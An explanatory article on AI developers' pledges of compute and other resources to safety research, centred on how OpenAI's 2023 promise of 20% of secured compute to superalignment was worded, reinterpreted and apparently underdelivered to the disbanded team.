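# AI Developers' Pledges of Resources to Safety Research, and Whether They Were Kept

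## What a pledge of safety resources is

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, on how to make AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intent. This is the best-known pledge of its kind, but AI companies and their founders have also promised staff, grants and shares for safety or for wider public purposes.

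Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They depend on compute, the chips and running time used to train, test and serve AI models. Compute capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, put OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Developers spend much of their money on compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reported from the company's prospectus that compute was Anthropic's biggest expense, at $8.95 billion including infrastructure for the first half of 2026.

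### Three uses for the same chips

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) sorts a frontier developer's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models on users' requests. Capability research is meant to make AI systems more capable, and includes training the next model and testing new ways to build it. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Alignment, the subject of OpenAI's promise, is the part of safety research concerned with getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.

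A chip can run only one of these jobs at a time, so every extra hour for safety research is taken from either serving customers or capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works through both cases. If the time comes from serving customers, stronger models arrive on the same dates as before, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, stronger models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but also prolongs exposure to the risks of existing models.

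According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds its compute, but serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. That spending includes some safety work, as Gan notes, so readers can't work out the safety share from these accounts.

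The line between safety and capability research is disputed because some safety work also makes models more capable, an effect called spillover. A likely example is one of the methods OpenAI wanted its new team to develop, which would train models on tasks that people find hard to grade, with other AI systems helping the graders. A company could use this method to keep a model honest on those tasks or to make the model better at them, so reasonable people will disagree about whether the chip-hours used for it count as safety research.

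### What counts as a pledge

A resource pledge is a public promise to devote an amount or share of compute, staff, money or equity to safety. Several other things look similar in headlines.

A company can revise a plan without breaking its word. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, described an internal compute budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. A team that loses chips in a reassessment has a grievance, but the company has not broken a promise to the public unless it had made one.

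A report of past resource use does not commit a developer to future use either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, describes how the company allocates its compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. If the share had fallen to 3% the next week, Anthropic would not have broken a pledge.

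Outsiders also propose figures, which become pledges only when a developer adopts them. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asked developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra, then the strongest public model, at 169 on that index.

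A pledge of resources also differs from a promise about results. Alongside its compute pledge, OpenAI announced a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, while acknowledging that success was not guaranteed. It could provide the promised compute and miss the goal, or reach the goal with far less compute.

### The five elements of a complete pledge

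Anyone who wants to know later whether a developer kept a pledge needs five things from it at the start:

1. **The resource.** Compute, staff, money or shares, and the unit for counting them.
2. **The numerator.** What work counts as safety spending.
3. **The denominator.** The total of which the pledged share is a share.
4. **The period.** When the spending starts and ends, and how it spreads over the time between.
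5. **The recipient and the checker.** Who gets the resource, and who confirms that it arrived.

Most of the difficulty with a pledged percentage comes from what counts as safety research and what total it is divided by. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of the disclosure they would like every developer to publish. In it, capability research takes 64% of compute, research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4%, classifiers that detect misuse take 4%, customers use 21%, and 7% sits idle. If all the research with minimal effect on capabilities is safety research, this allocation gives safety 4% of total compute, 8% if the misuse classifiers are included, or about 6% if they are excluded and the total is research compute alone. Dean and Larsen also count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, even if it helps safety too,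 so a developer with a looser rule could report a larger safety share from the same logs.

"Our compute" also has several meanings. Secured compute is what a company owns or has contracted for at a stated date, whether or not it is running yet, and it can be far larger than what the company is using. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion. A fifth of that is about $180 billion, while a fifth of the half-year compute bill is about $1.8 billion, although the larger sum covers many years. At Google and Meta, the term is ambiguous for a different reason. The parent company's chips also serve its cloud business and other internal uses, and Epoch AI doubts that the frontier labs there use even half of the total.

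When total compute is growing quickly, the date on which the total is measured matters just as much. If a developer pledges a fifth of the compute it holds on the day of the announcement, and its installed compute then doubles every six months, it will have sixteen times as much after two years. The pledged amount will then be 1.25% of the total, even if the developer keeps its pledge. Gan's model uses this growth rate, which Gan calls a fast case. Anthropic's compute spending grew about that fast from mid-2025 to mid-2026.

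A pledge of a fixed sum has no denominator, but if the sum stands for compute, the amount of compute depends on the price. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the chip maker, has promised computing worth $250 million to AI safety researchers in the United Kingdom. The number of chip-hours they get depends on the rate Nvidia and its cloud partners apply.

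OpenAI's pledge shows the problem with leaving the period unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether its share meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or small amounts followed by a large final year. A pledge can also start when a condition is met instead of on a set date, as with the capability score in ptd's proposal. The company then doesn't have to guess when the money will matter, but this adds an argument over whether its models have met the condition.

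Recipients are well placed to check whether a pledge was kept because they know what they received, but not when they work for the company that made it. The people who spoke to Kahn did so anonymously, saying they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares. Dean and Larsen therefore want an outside auditor to verify a developer's figures, and the developer to publish them through a channel that carries a penalty for misreporting.

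Here are two pledges from an invented developer, Larkfield. The first has all five elements:

> From January 2027 to December 2028, Larkfield will use at least 15% of its chip-hours each quarter, including those on rented chips, for research into keeping AI systems under human control. It will not count any project toward this share if it also uses the results to train more capable models. The hours will go to its alignment team. An outside auditor will read the usage logs and publish the share every quarter.

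The other is the kind that fits on a slide:

> Larkfield will dedicate 15% of its compute to safety.

The short version gives only the resource and a number. "Safety" could include the filter that stops a chatbot from swearing. The 15% might apply to chips in use or to chips on order, and Larkfield could claim to have kept its pledge after reaching 15% for a single week. Under the long version, an auditor could find that Larkfield had broken its pledge in April 2027, once the first quarter's logs were available.

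The long version still leaves two things open. One is additionality, or whether a pledge causes spending that would not have happened anyway. If Larkfield already spends 16% of its chip-hours this way, it can keep the pledge without changing anything, so it is useful to have a report of last year's spending before the pledge is made. The other is the source of the compute. Larkfield could take the hours from its customers and keep capability research at full speed, or it could slow that research down. The difference matters to anyone worried about the pace of AI development.

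### Why ask for inputs

Safety research is meant to make systems safer, but the main reason to ask for a pledge of resources is that an auditor can count inputs, such as chips, before there are any results to judge. OpenAI's four-year goal ran to July 2027, and OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved, which could take years more. Reporters were asking within the first year whether the chips had arrived. It is also fairer to hold a company to its budget, because it controls what it spends but not whether a line of research works.

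Compute suits this purpose better than most inputs. Gan draws on earlier work to argue that outsiders can detect and quantify compute, and that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. But telling safety research from capability research is harder, so the amount of compute used for safety is harder to count than the total.

Gan's model also gives some support to promising a share early, before anyone knows which safety methods work. In it, a regulator fixes constant shares of compute without knowing which of 13 possible safety technologies is the true one. For the ten in which safety work does not advance capability, the fixed rule's probability of catastrophe was within 0.28 percentage points of the best a regulator who knew the answer could achieve. Where safety work does advance capability, the gap was larger, reaching 5.9 points in one of the main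 cases. In that case, safety work made up for part of the capability it displaced, so a better-informed regulator would have required more of it. The model uses assumed numbers and a regulator who can observe and enforce every allocation, so its results bear on whether an early commitment is wasteful but hardly at all on whether a company would honour one.

The standard objection is that money spent is not safety gained. Anthropic made a mild form of it about its own 6% figure: compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research relies more on human expertise, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* relayed. Gan builds the same thought into a formula. With a safety share *s* and a starting share of 5%, the speed of safety learning relative to the start is

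$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute (a developer learns from studying the models it has already released, for example), though the true fraction is unknown. The other half has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, doubling the share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by half. If nine tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, doubling the share would speed it up by only about 4%. A compute target can also distort the work, since a developer that has pledged a fifth of its chips has a reason to favour experiments that use a lot of them.

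These are good reasons not to treat a kept pledge as evidence of a safer model, but they are a much weaker defense of a developer that has fallen short of its pledge. Some research needs chips, and one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of them had stymied the OpenAI team's more ambitious ideas.

### Pledges of compute and equity

Pledges with publicly stated amounts vary in how closely they relate to safety research. Anthropic's share pledge goes to a fund for the "public good", which could pay for nonprofit donations, direct payments to particular populations and work on AI's effect on jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. The pledges by the company's co-founders are non-binding, according to Mint's overview of the prospectus.

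| Resource | Who promised | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | OpenAI | July 2023 | 20% of the compute secured to date, over four years |
| Compute | Nvidia | October 2026 | $250 million of computing, over five years |
| Equity | Anthropic | October 2026 | 5% of the company's shares |
| Equity | Anthropic's co-founders | By October 2026 | 80% of their own shares |

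## What OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of compute promised

OpenAI announced its pledge on 5 July 2023, along with a new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team and wrote the announcement. They thought superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. The main alignment method at the time relied on people judging models' behaviour, and OpenAI expected this to fail once the models were much smarter than their judges. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

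The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run a great many copies of it. Leike explained it three weeks later to Filan (2023), in *24*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team had about 20 people, and he doubted it would pass 100 within the four years. If the automated researcher worked, the team could get more alignment research done by running it on more chips. Leike gave this bet on "turning compute into alignment" as the reason for the pledge.

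When Filan asked why the figure was 20% and not 5% or 80%, Leike said it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether the company could still train state-of-the-art models. He called the pledge the largest single investment in alignment to date, and thought it might exceed all the others combined. Outsiders couldn't check this, because OpenAI's announcement gave no amount in chips or dollars.

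### The wording and the five elements

OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Of the five elements of a complete pledge, the resource is the clearest, since OpenAI specified compute rather than money or staff. But it did not name a unit. A company can hold compute as chips that it runs for years or as a contract for a set number of chip-hours, and a fifth of one may be a very different amount from a fifth of the other.

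The pledge was for work on aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety research. OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike told Filan that the day-to-day alignment of OpenAI's products had moved to other teams and involved probably more than a hundred people. On the natural reading, the compute those people used would not count toward the 20%.

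The boundary between superintelligence alignment and product development is still blurry. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment". Leike also hoped that the team's methods would help align the next major model, GPT-5, because this would show whether they worked. If OpenAI used one of those methods to train GPT-5, it could argue that the training run was a test of superintelligence alignment, while a sceptic could call it product development.

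The pledged 20% could also have included compute that OpenAI was already using for alignment research. Most of its earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to Leike's posts in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and OpenAI did not publish how much compute those researchers were already using.

The 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", which Leike defined as everything it could use at that moment plus everything it had ordered. He stressed that this was "actually really a lot", but it excluded anything ordered after July 2023. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as it acquired more, and Leike said it depended on how things went.

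In OpenAI's pledge, "over the next four years" can modify either "dedicating" or "secured". On the first reading, OpenAI would spend a fifth of its 2023 compute over four years. On the second, the total would include compute that OpenAI acquired later. Press reports at the launch differed on this: The Decoder wrote of 20% of "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The words "to date" and Leike's definition both support the first reading.

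The pledge covered July 2023 to July 2027, the same four years as the research goal, and OpenAI set no minimum for any year. The summary at the top of the announcement does not mention a period for the compute, so someone who read only that could reasonably have expected the team to get the full 20% at once.

OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The team was the obvious main claimant, but OpenAI did not promise it the full 20%. In the summary, OpenAI announced the team and the compute in the same sentence and dedicated the compute to "this effort". In the main text, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said that others would contribute. Leike first told Filan that the compute was for "this effort", then rephrased it as "the effort of aligning superintelligence".

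OpenAI did not name anyone to check whether it kept the compute pledge. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its research goal. He also wanted independent auditors to judge whether OpenAI's models were aligned, since people inside a company can easily convince themselves of what suits them. The same reasoning applies to the compute, but OpenAI offered no audit or regular report of how much it had delivered.

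The five elements don't cover whether OpenAI had to use the compute or only make it available. Leike told Filan that the team might need much less than the full amount, or might need more and have to go back and ask. He said the commitment mattered because the team then knew that "there will be compute to do this". If the pledge was to make compute available, OpenAI could keep it even if the team left many of its hours unused, but not if OpenAI refused a reasonable request while the team was still below its share. If it was a promise to use the compute, unused hours would count as a shortfall. The first reading fits the pledge's purpose better, because a research team should not use chip-hours just to meet a quota.

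### How the 20% could spread over four years

In full, the three schedules that one of Kahn's sources thought possible were:

- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% in each of the four years
- 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth

The source did not say what each percentage was a share of. If it was compute secured by July 2023, as the announcement implies, the schedules differ in total compute as well as timing. Under the first, the team has a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years. Under the other two, the yearly figures add up to 20%, so the team's four-year total equals the use of a fifth of those chips for one year, a quarter of the total under the first schedule.

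The first schedule makes sense if secured compute is a set of machines. If OpenAI had a thousand chips, it would reserve two hundred for the alignment researchers until July 2027. The 5% schedule makes sense if secured compute is a fixed quantity of chip time, of which the researchers get a fifth in four equal parts. Both are reasonable readings of the sentence.

The research plan provides some basis for the back-loaded schedule, although the schedule looks like an evasion. Leike told Filan that he wanted to know within two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it within three. The last year would go to using it on the harder problem. The team had already tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on alignment research and found it not very useful. A team with this timetable would need far more compute at the end than at the beginning.

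But the team also needed compute in the first three years, for experiments that would give it something worth scaling up in the fourth. A schedule that provided almost none until the last year could leave too little for those experiments, and it would make the pledge nearly impossible to check before it expired. Since OpenAI set no yearly minimum, it could in principle provide the whole amount in the first half of 2027 and say that it had kept the pledge.

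A fourth possibility came in August 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the commitment was at least 20% for safety efforts "across the entire company".

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how much the denominator matters, and are not estimates of OpenAI's compute. Let *C* be the computing capacity OpenAI had secured in July 2023, and suppose all of it was running from the first day and stayed usable for four years. A compute-year is one unit of capacity used for one year. If OpenAI gives a fifth of this capacity to alignment for four years, it provides

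$$0.2 \times 4C = 0.8C \text{ compute-years}$$

If OpenAI adds no chips, its total use over the period is 4*C* and the pledge is 20% of that. If it keeps adding chips, the total grows but the pledge stays at 0.8*C*. The table shows two rates of growth, with each increase at the start of a year.

| Year from July 2023 | Capacity if it doubles yearly | Pledged 0.2*C* as a share | Capacity if it triples yearly | Pledged 0.2*C* as a share |
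|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* | 20% | *C* | 20% |
| 2 | 2*C* | 10% | 3*C* | 6.7% |
| 3 | 4*C* | 5% | 9*C* | 2.2% |
| 4 | 8*C* | 2.5% | 27*C* | 0.7% |
| All four | 15*C* | 5.3% | 40*C* | 2.0% |

More generally, if capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, the pledge's share of all the compute used over the four years is

$$\frac{0.8}{1+g+g^2+g^3}$$

With the fast growth in Gan's scenario, where capacity doubles every six months, *g* is 4 and the share falls to about 0.9%.

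OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing capacity it held on one date, *C*. A pledge of 20% of current use would have grown with the company. If capacity doubled yearly, that pledge would come to 3*C* compute-years over the four-year period, almost four times the actual pledge. If capacity tripled yearly, it would come to 8*C*, ten times the actual pledge.

| Reading | Compute-years over four years | Share of total use if capacity doubles yearly | Share of total use if capacity triples yearly |
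|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of *C* in each year | 0.8*C* | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% of *C* in each year | 0.2*C* | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 1% or 2% of *C* for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.2*C* | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the compute in use in each year | 3*C* or 8*C* | 20% | 20% |

Growth also makes a stock pledge easier to meet if the developer postpones it. OpenAI can't save unused chip-hours from 2023, so it would have to provide the postponed compute from its fourth-year capacity. Under the back-loaded schedule, it would owe between 14% and 17% of *C* that year. If capacity had doubled every year, that would be only about 2% of its fourth-year capacity, compared with around a seventh of its first-year capacity.

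The calculation may understate the pledge in one way and overstate it in another. Leike's definition included chips on order, so the capacity running in the first year was probably smaller than *C*. If only half of it was running, 0.2*C* would have been 40% of OpenAI's working compute that year, a very heavy demand on a company that also wanted to train its next model. Some of the chips or rental contracts also may not have lasted until 2027. If OpenAI could use all of *C* for only two years, a fifth of it would come to 0.4*C* compute-years instead of 0.8*C*.

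There is a reasonable case for pledging a share of the compute a company has already secured. The company knows how much it has bought and ordered, but it can't foresee how much a share of its future compute would be. Filan suggested that OpenAI chose its wording for this reason. A fixed amount also protects the researchers if the company stops growing. Leike did not claim to know how much compute the researchers would need, and he was optimistic that they could get more if they found a good way to use it.

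The wording did not suit OpenAI's plan. The team expected to need the most compute late in the period, when an amount fixed in 2023 would be the smallest share of what the company had. By then it would also be studying larger models, which generally take more compute to experiment on. Leike was optimistic about getting more, but the pledge did not promise it. Later proposals for safety minimums tend to avoid this problem by asking for a share of current budgets.

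### The wording since 2023

Many people have since repeated the pledge without the words "secured to date". In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research. Under that wording, the pledge would be almost four times as large as the original if capacity doubled every year. OpenAI shares the blame, since it could have prevented the confusion by publishing the amount in chip-hours.

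In September 2026, OpenAI's website still carried the July 2023 announcement with its original wording and no note that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. *OpenAI safety update* (OpenAI, 2024), a list of ten safety practices published also in May 2024, was still online too. It includes alignment research and a general assurance that investment in safety will increase, but not the 20% or any other share of compute.

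There may be a third version of the pledge. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record by a service that monitors companies' published policies, attributes the phrase "committing 20% of our compute" to an OpenAI safety page in May 2026. If OpenAI did publish those words then, it would have been describing a share of its current compute, which is a much larger promise. The record is weak evidence, because ConductAtlas assigns it medium confidence and the quoted passage describes the Superalignment team as still active two years after OpenAI closed it. OpenAI should be held to the July 2023 sentence unless it confirms the later wording.

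## Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. People who worked on the team or close to it have told reporters that it received a small fraction of the promised compute. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was keeping the pledge, which by then it described as covering safety work across the whole company. OpenAI does not appear to have published any figures, so nearly all the evidence is testimony.

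### What the team received

Kahn's report in Fortune came out on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike posted publicly about his resignation. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team the promised compute. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget instead, and everyone Kahn spoke to said that its share never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

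OpenAI researchers could ask for extra chips between budget rounds, known as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

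The refusals are more damaging to OpenAI than the small budget. Managers turned down the team's requests for more compute while it was still far below the pledged share. If the team had never asked, OpenAI could reasonably say that the compute was there when needed, since a team of about 25 people might not have needed a fifth of the company's chips in its first year.

The team did do some research. In December 2023 it released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, as a small-scale stand-in for people controlling a superintelligence.

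Leike was the first to complain under his own name. He posted that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. Leike ran the team, so he was better placed than almost anyone to know what it received. But in the posts that Kahn quotes, he describes a shortage without giving its size or mentioning the 20%. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* later summarised his complaint as a claim that OpenAI had not kept the commitment, which goes further than those posts.

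Other former employees had a financial reason to stay quiet. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The agreements help explain why Kahn's sources wanted anonymity, but because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge how much each of them knew.

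### The figure of 1 to 2%

Kahn's report has no figure for the compute the team received. One appeared in 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger thezvi quotes its passage on the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between 1% and 2% of "the company's compute". A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but the passage includes no denial of the other claims.

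The 1 to 2% is therefore an estimate by four people who may not have seen the budget. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation attributed the figure to the New Yorker's reporting without mentioning the four people.

The sources' phrase "the company's compute" could mean everything OpenAI had secured by July 2023, including chips on order, or only the chips that were running while the team existed. It is also unclear whether the four people were counting chips or computing capacity. If they were counting chips, and most of the team's chips were old, the team's share of OpenAI's computing capacity was below 1 to 2%.

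Farrow and Marantz valued the promised 20% at potentially more than a billion dollars. If 20% was worth exactly a billion, 1 to 2% would be worth $50 million to $100 million over the four years. The team existed for less than a quarter of that time, so it would have received roughly $10 million to $20 million worth of compute.

The two investigations may not be independent, because the team was small and some of the New Yorker's four sources may have been among Kahn's six. One of Kahn's sources had also used the figure "1% or 2%" in 2024 when describing the back-loaded schedule, and may already have known the team's real share. The accounts are at least consistent with each other, and OpenAI could have settled the matter at any time by publishing the team's budget.

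The New Yorker also reports that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this is accurate, a senior executive knew that OpenAI was not delivering what it had announced. The article does not identify who described the conversation, so the account deserves some caution. Murati's answer makes more sense if she, like the team, understood the pledge to mean a large part of OpenAI's chips than if she understood it to mean 1% or 2% a year, since OpenAI was apparently providing about that much.

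### When the shortage began

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that its access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. After the staff rebelled, he said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. Altman returned as chief executive, while Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. Without Sutskever, the five sources said, the team had no one with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue for its share of compute. One source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

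These accounts are mostly compatible. Access could have been poor before November and then got worse, and all the sources agreed that the team never got near 20%, even in the four months before the crisis. Leike wrote only of "the past few months", which supports the majority's account, while Murati's reported remark that the pledge had never been realistic supports the lone source's.

The explanation for the shortfall depends on when it began. If it began with the crisis, the pledge relied on one executive's standing in the company. If it began in July 2023, OpenAI never started to carry out the pledge, and Sutskever's loss of standing made an existing shortage worse.

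### The closure of the team

Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), and Leike's resignation followed the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

OpenAI presented this as a reorganisation. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm rather than keep them isolated. Holmes was open to the idea but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

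Closing the team made the pledge much harder to check, but did not by itself break it, because the pledge was not limited to one team. While the team existed, its members could compare what OpenAI had announced with what they received. After May 2024 the researchers were spread across the company, and no single group could notice that the compute had not arrived.

### OpenAI's account

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted close feedback, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe to testing the models OpenAI was developing. His account of the reply does not mention the 20% or any denial that the team was short of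 compute.

Two months later, on 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman after employees had warned that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of its latest model, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). In the letter, published by Schatz's office, they asked what percentage OpenAI was dedicating to AI safety if it did not plan to honour the 20% pledge.

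Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period, and that it continued to uphold this commitment. He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not just for a specific team. In his answer on the pledge, he did not say how much compute OpenAI had used so far. The senators' letter and BNN Bloomberg's (2024) report of the promise both left out the word "secured."

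Altman posted a similar statement on X the next day, in which he wrote "at least 20%". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduced the post but described the commitment as "up to 20%".

The three versions of the pledge differ in almost every element:

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Letter to senators, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
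| Amount | 20% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| Share of what | Compute "secured to date" | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | "The computing resources" |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | AI safety | Safety efforts |
| Recipient | A new team, with many others contributing | Safety efforts across the company | "The entire company" |
| Period | Four years | Multiple years | Not stated |

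Kwon had a point about who would receive the resources, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Outsiders often missed this. In the month of the announcement, for example, Shapira's opinion piece *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* described the 20% as going to the Superalignment team.

The change of purpose is much harder to defend, because the 2023 announcement set superintelligence alignment apart from product safety. Altman introduced the 2024 version with "as we said last july", but OpenAI had not made that promise in July 2023. If filters against misuse and safety tests of new products count, OpenAI could meet much of the 20% with work it would have done anyway. The broader purpose therefore weakens the promise overall, even with the added "at least".

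### The pledge against each reading

The New Yorker's figure can be used to check whether OpenAI kept its promise during the pledge's first year. The table is based on the assumption that "the company's compute" was about the same as the compute secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Share due in the first year | Result if the team received 1 to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute in each year | 20% | Short by a factor of 10 to 20 |
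| 5% in each year | 5% | Short by a factor of 2.5 to 5 |
| 1% or 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1% or 2% | On schedule |
| At least 20% for safety across the company | No yearly minimum | No figures to check |

The assumption about the denominator could be wrong in either direction. If only half of the secured compute was running in the first year, and the four people meant running compute, the team's share of the secured total was 0.5% to 1%, and the shortfall was twice as large. If OpenAI's capacity grew quickly, 1 to 2% of it would have been a larger share of the 2023 amount. Suppose that all the secured compute was running on the first day and that capacity then doubled every six months. Measured in multiples of the 2023 compute, average capacity over the team's ten months would be

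$$\frac{1}{10}\int_0^{10} 2^{t/6}\,dt \approx 1.9$$

where *t* is the number of months since July 2023. Two percent of that is about 3.8% of the 2023 compute, still below the 5% that the second reading requires. Even under these generous assumptions, the team's share falls short on both of the schedules that spread the compute evenly.

OpenAI could reply that other teams were also working on superintelligence alignment. To satisfy the first reading, those teams would have had to use at least 18% of the secured compute on it, which is hard to believe when managers were refusing extra chips to the team OpenAI had created for that work. Under the second reading, the gap is only 3 to 4%, and OpenAI could perhaps claim to have filled it by counting part of its ordinary model training as alignment research. Kwon's letter made neither claim, because he wrote about AI safety in general.

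OpenAI may still have planned to provide most of the compute near the end of the four years, but there are reasons to doubt it. No one at OpenAI has said publicly that this was the plan, and according to Kahn's source, no one told the team either. The team would have wanted to know, since expecting a large amount of compute in the fourth year would affect which experiments it should run in the first three. The team also lasted less than a year, so the compute would now have to go to researchers elsewhere in the company.

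On this reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide what it promised, so it is too early to say that it has broken the pledge as worded. There is much stronger evidence that it failed to do what the announcement led people, including those it put in charge of the work, to expect. For ten months it gave them a small budget and refused their requests for more, without telling them when the rest would come.

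### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. The trial put former employees and board members under oath, giving them an opportunity to reveal more about the pledge.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, testified on 7 May. The team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute, like the amounts Microsoft supplied. Campbell agreed that commercial products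 needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The newspaper's account does not include the 20% pledge, and she may not have known the budget of a team she did not belong to.

The same account dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, when Campbell learned that OpenAI was dissolving her own team. Fortune and Bloomberg reported the Superalignment closure when it happened, in May 2024, so the later date is probably a mistake or a mix-up of the two events.

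Jurors also watched a video deposition by Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman. She said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he was telling it. Her testimony is a reason to want evidence for Altman's assurance about the 20%, but she had opposed him in the boardroom dispute and was not talking about compute.

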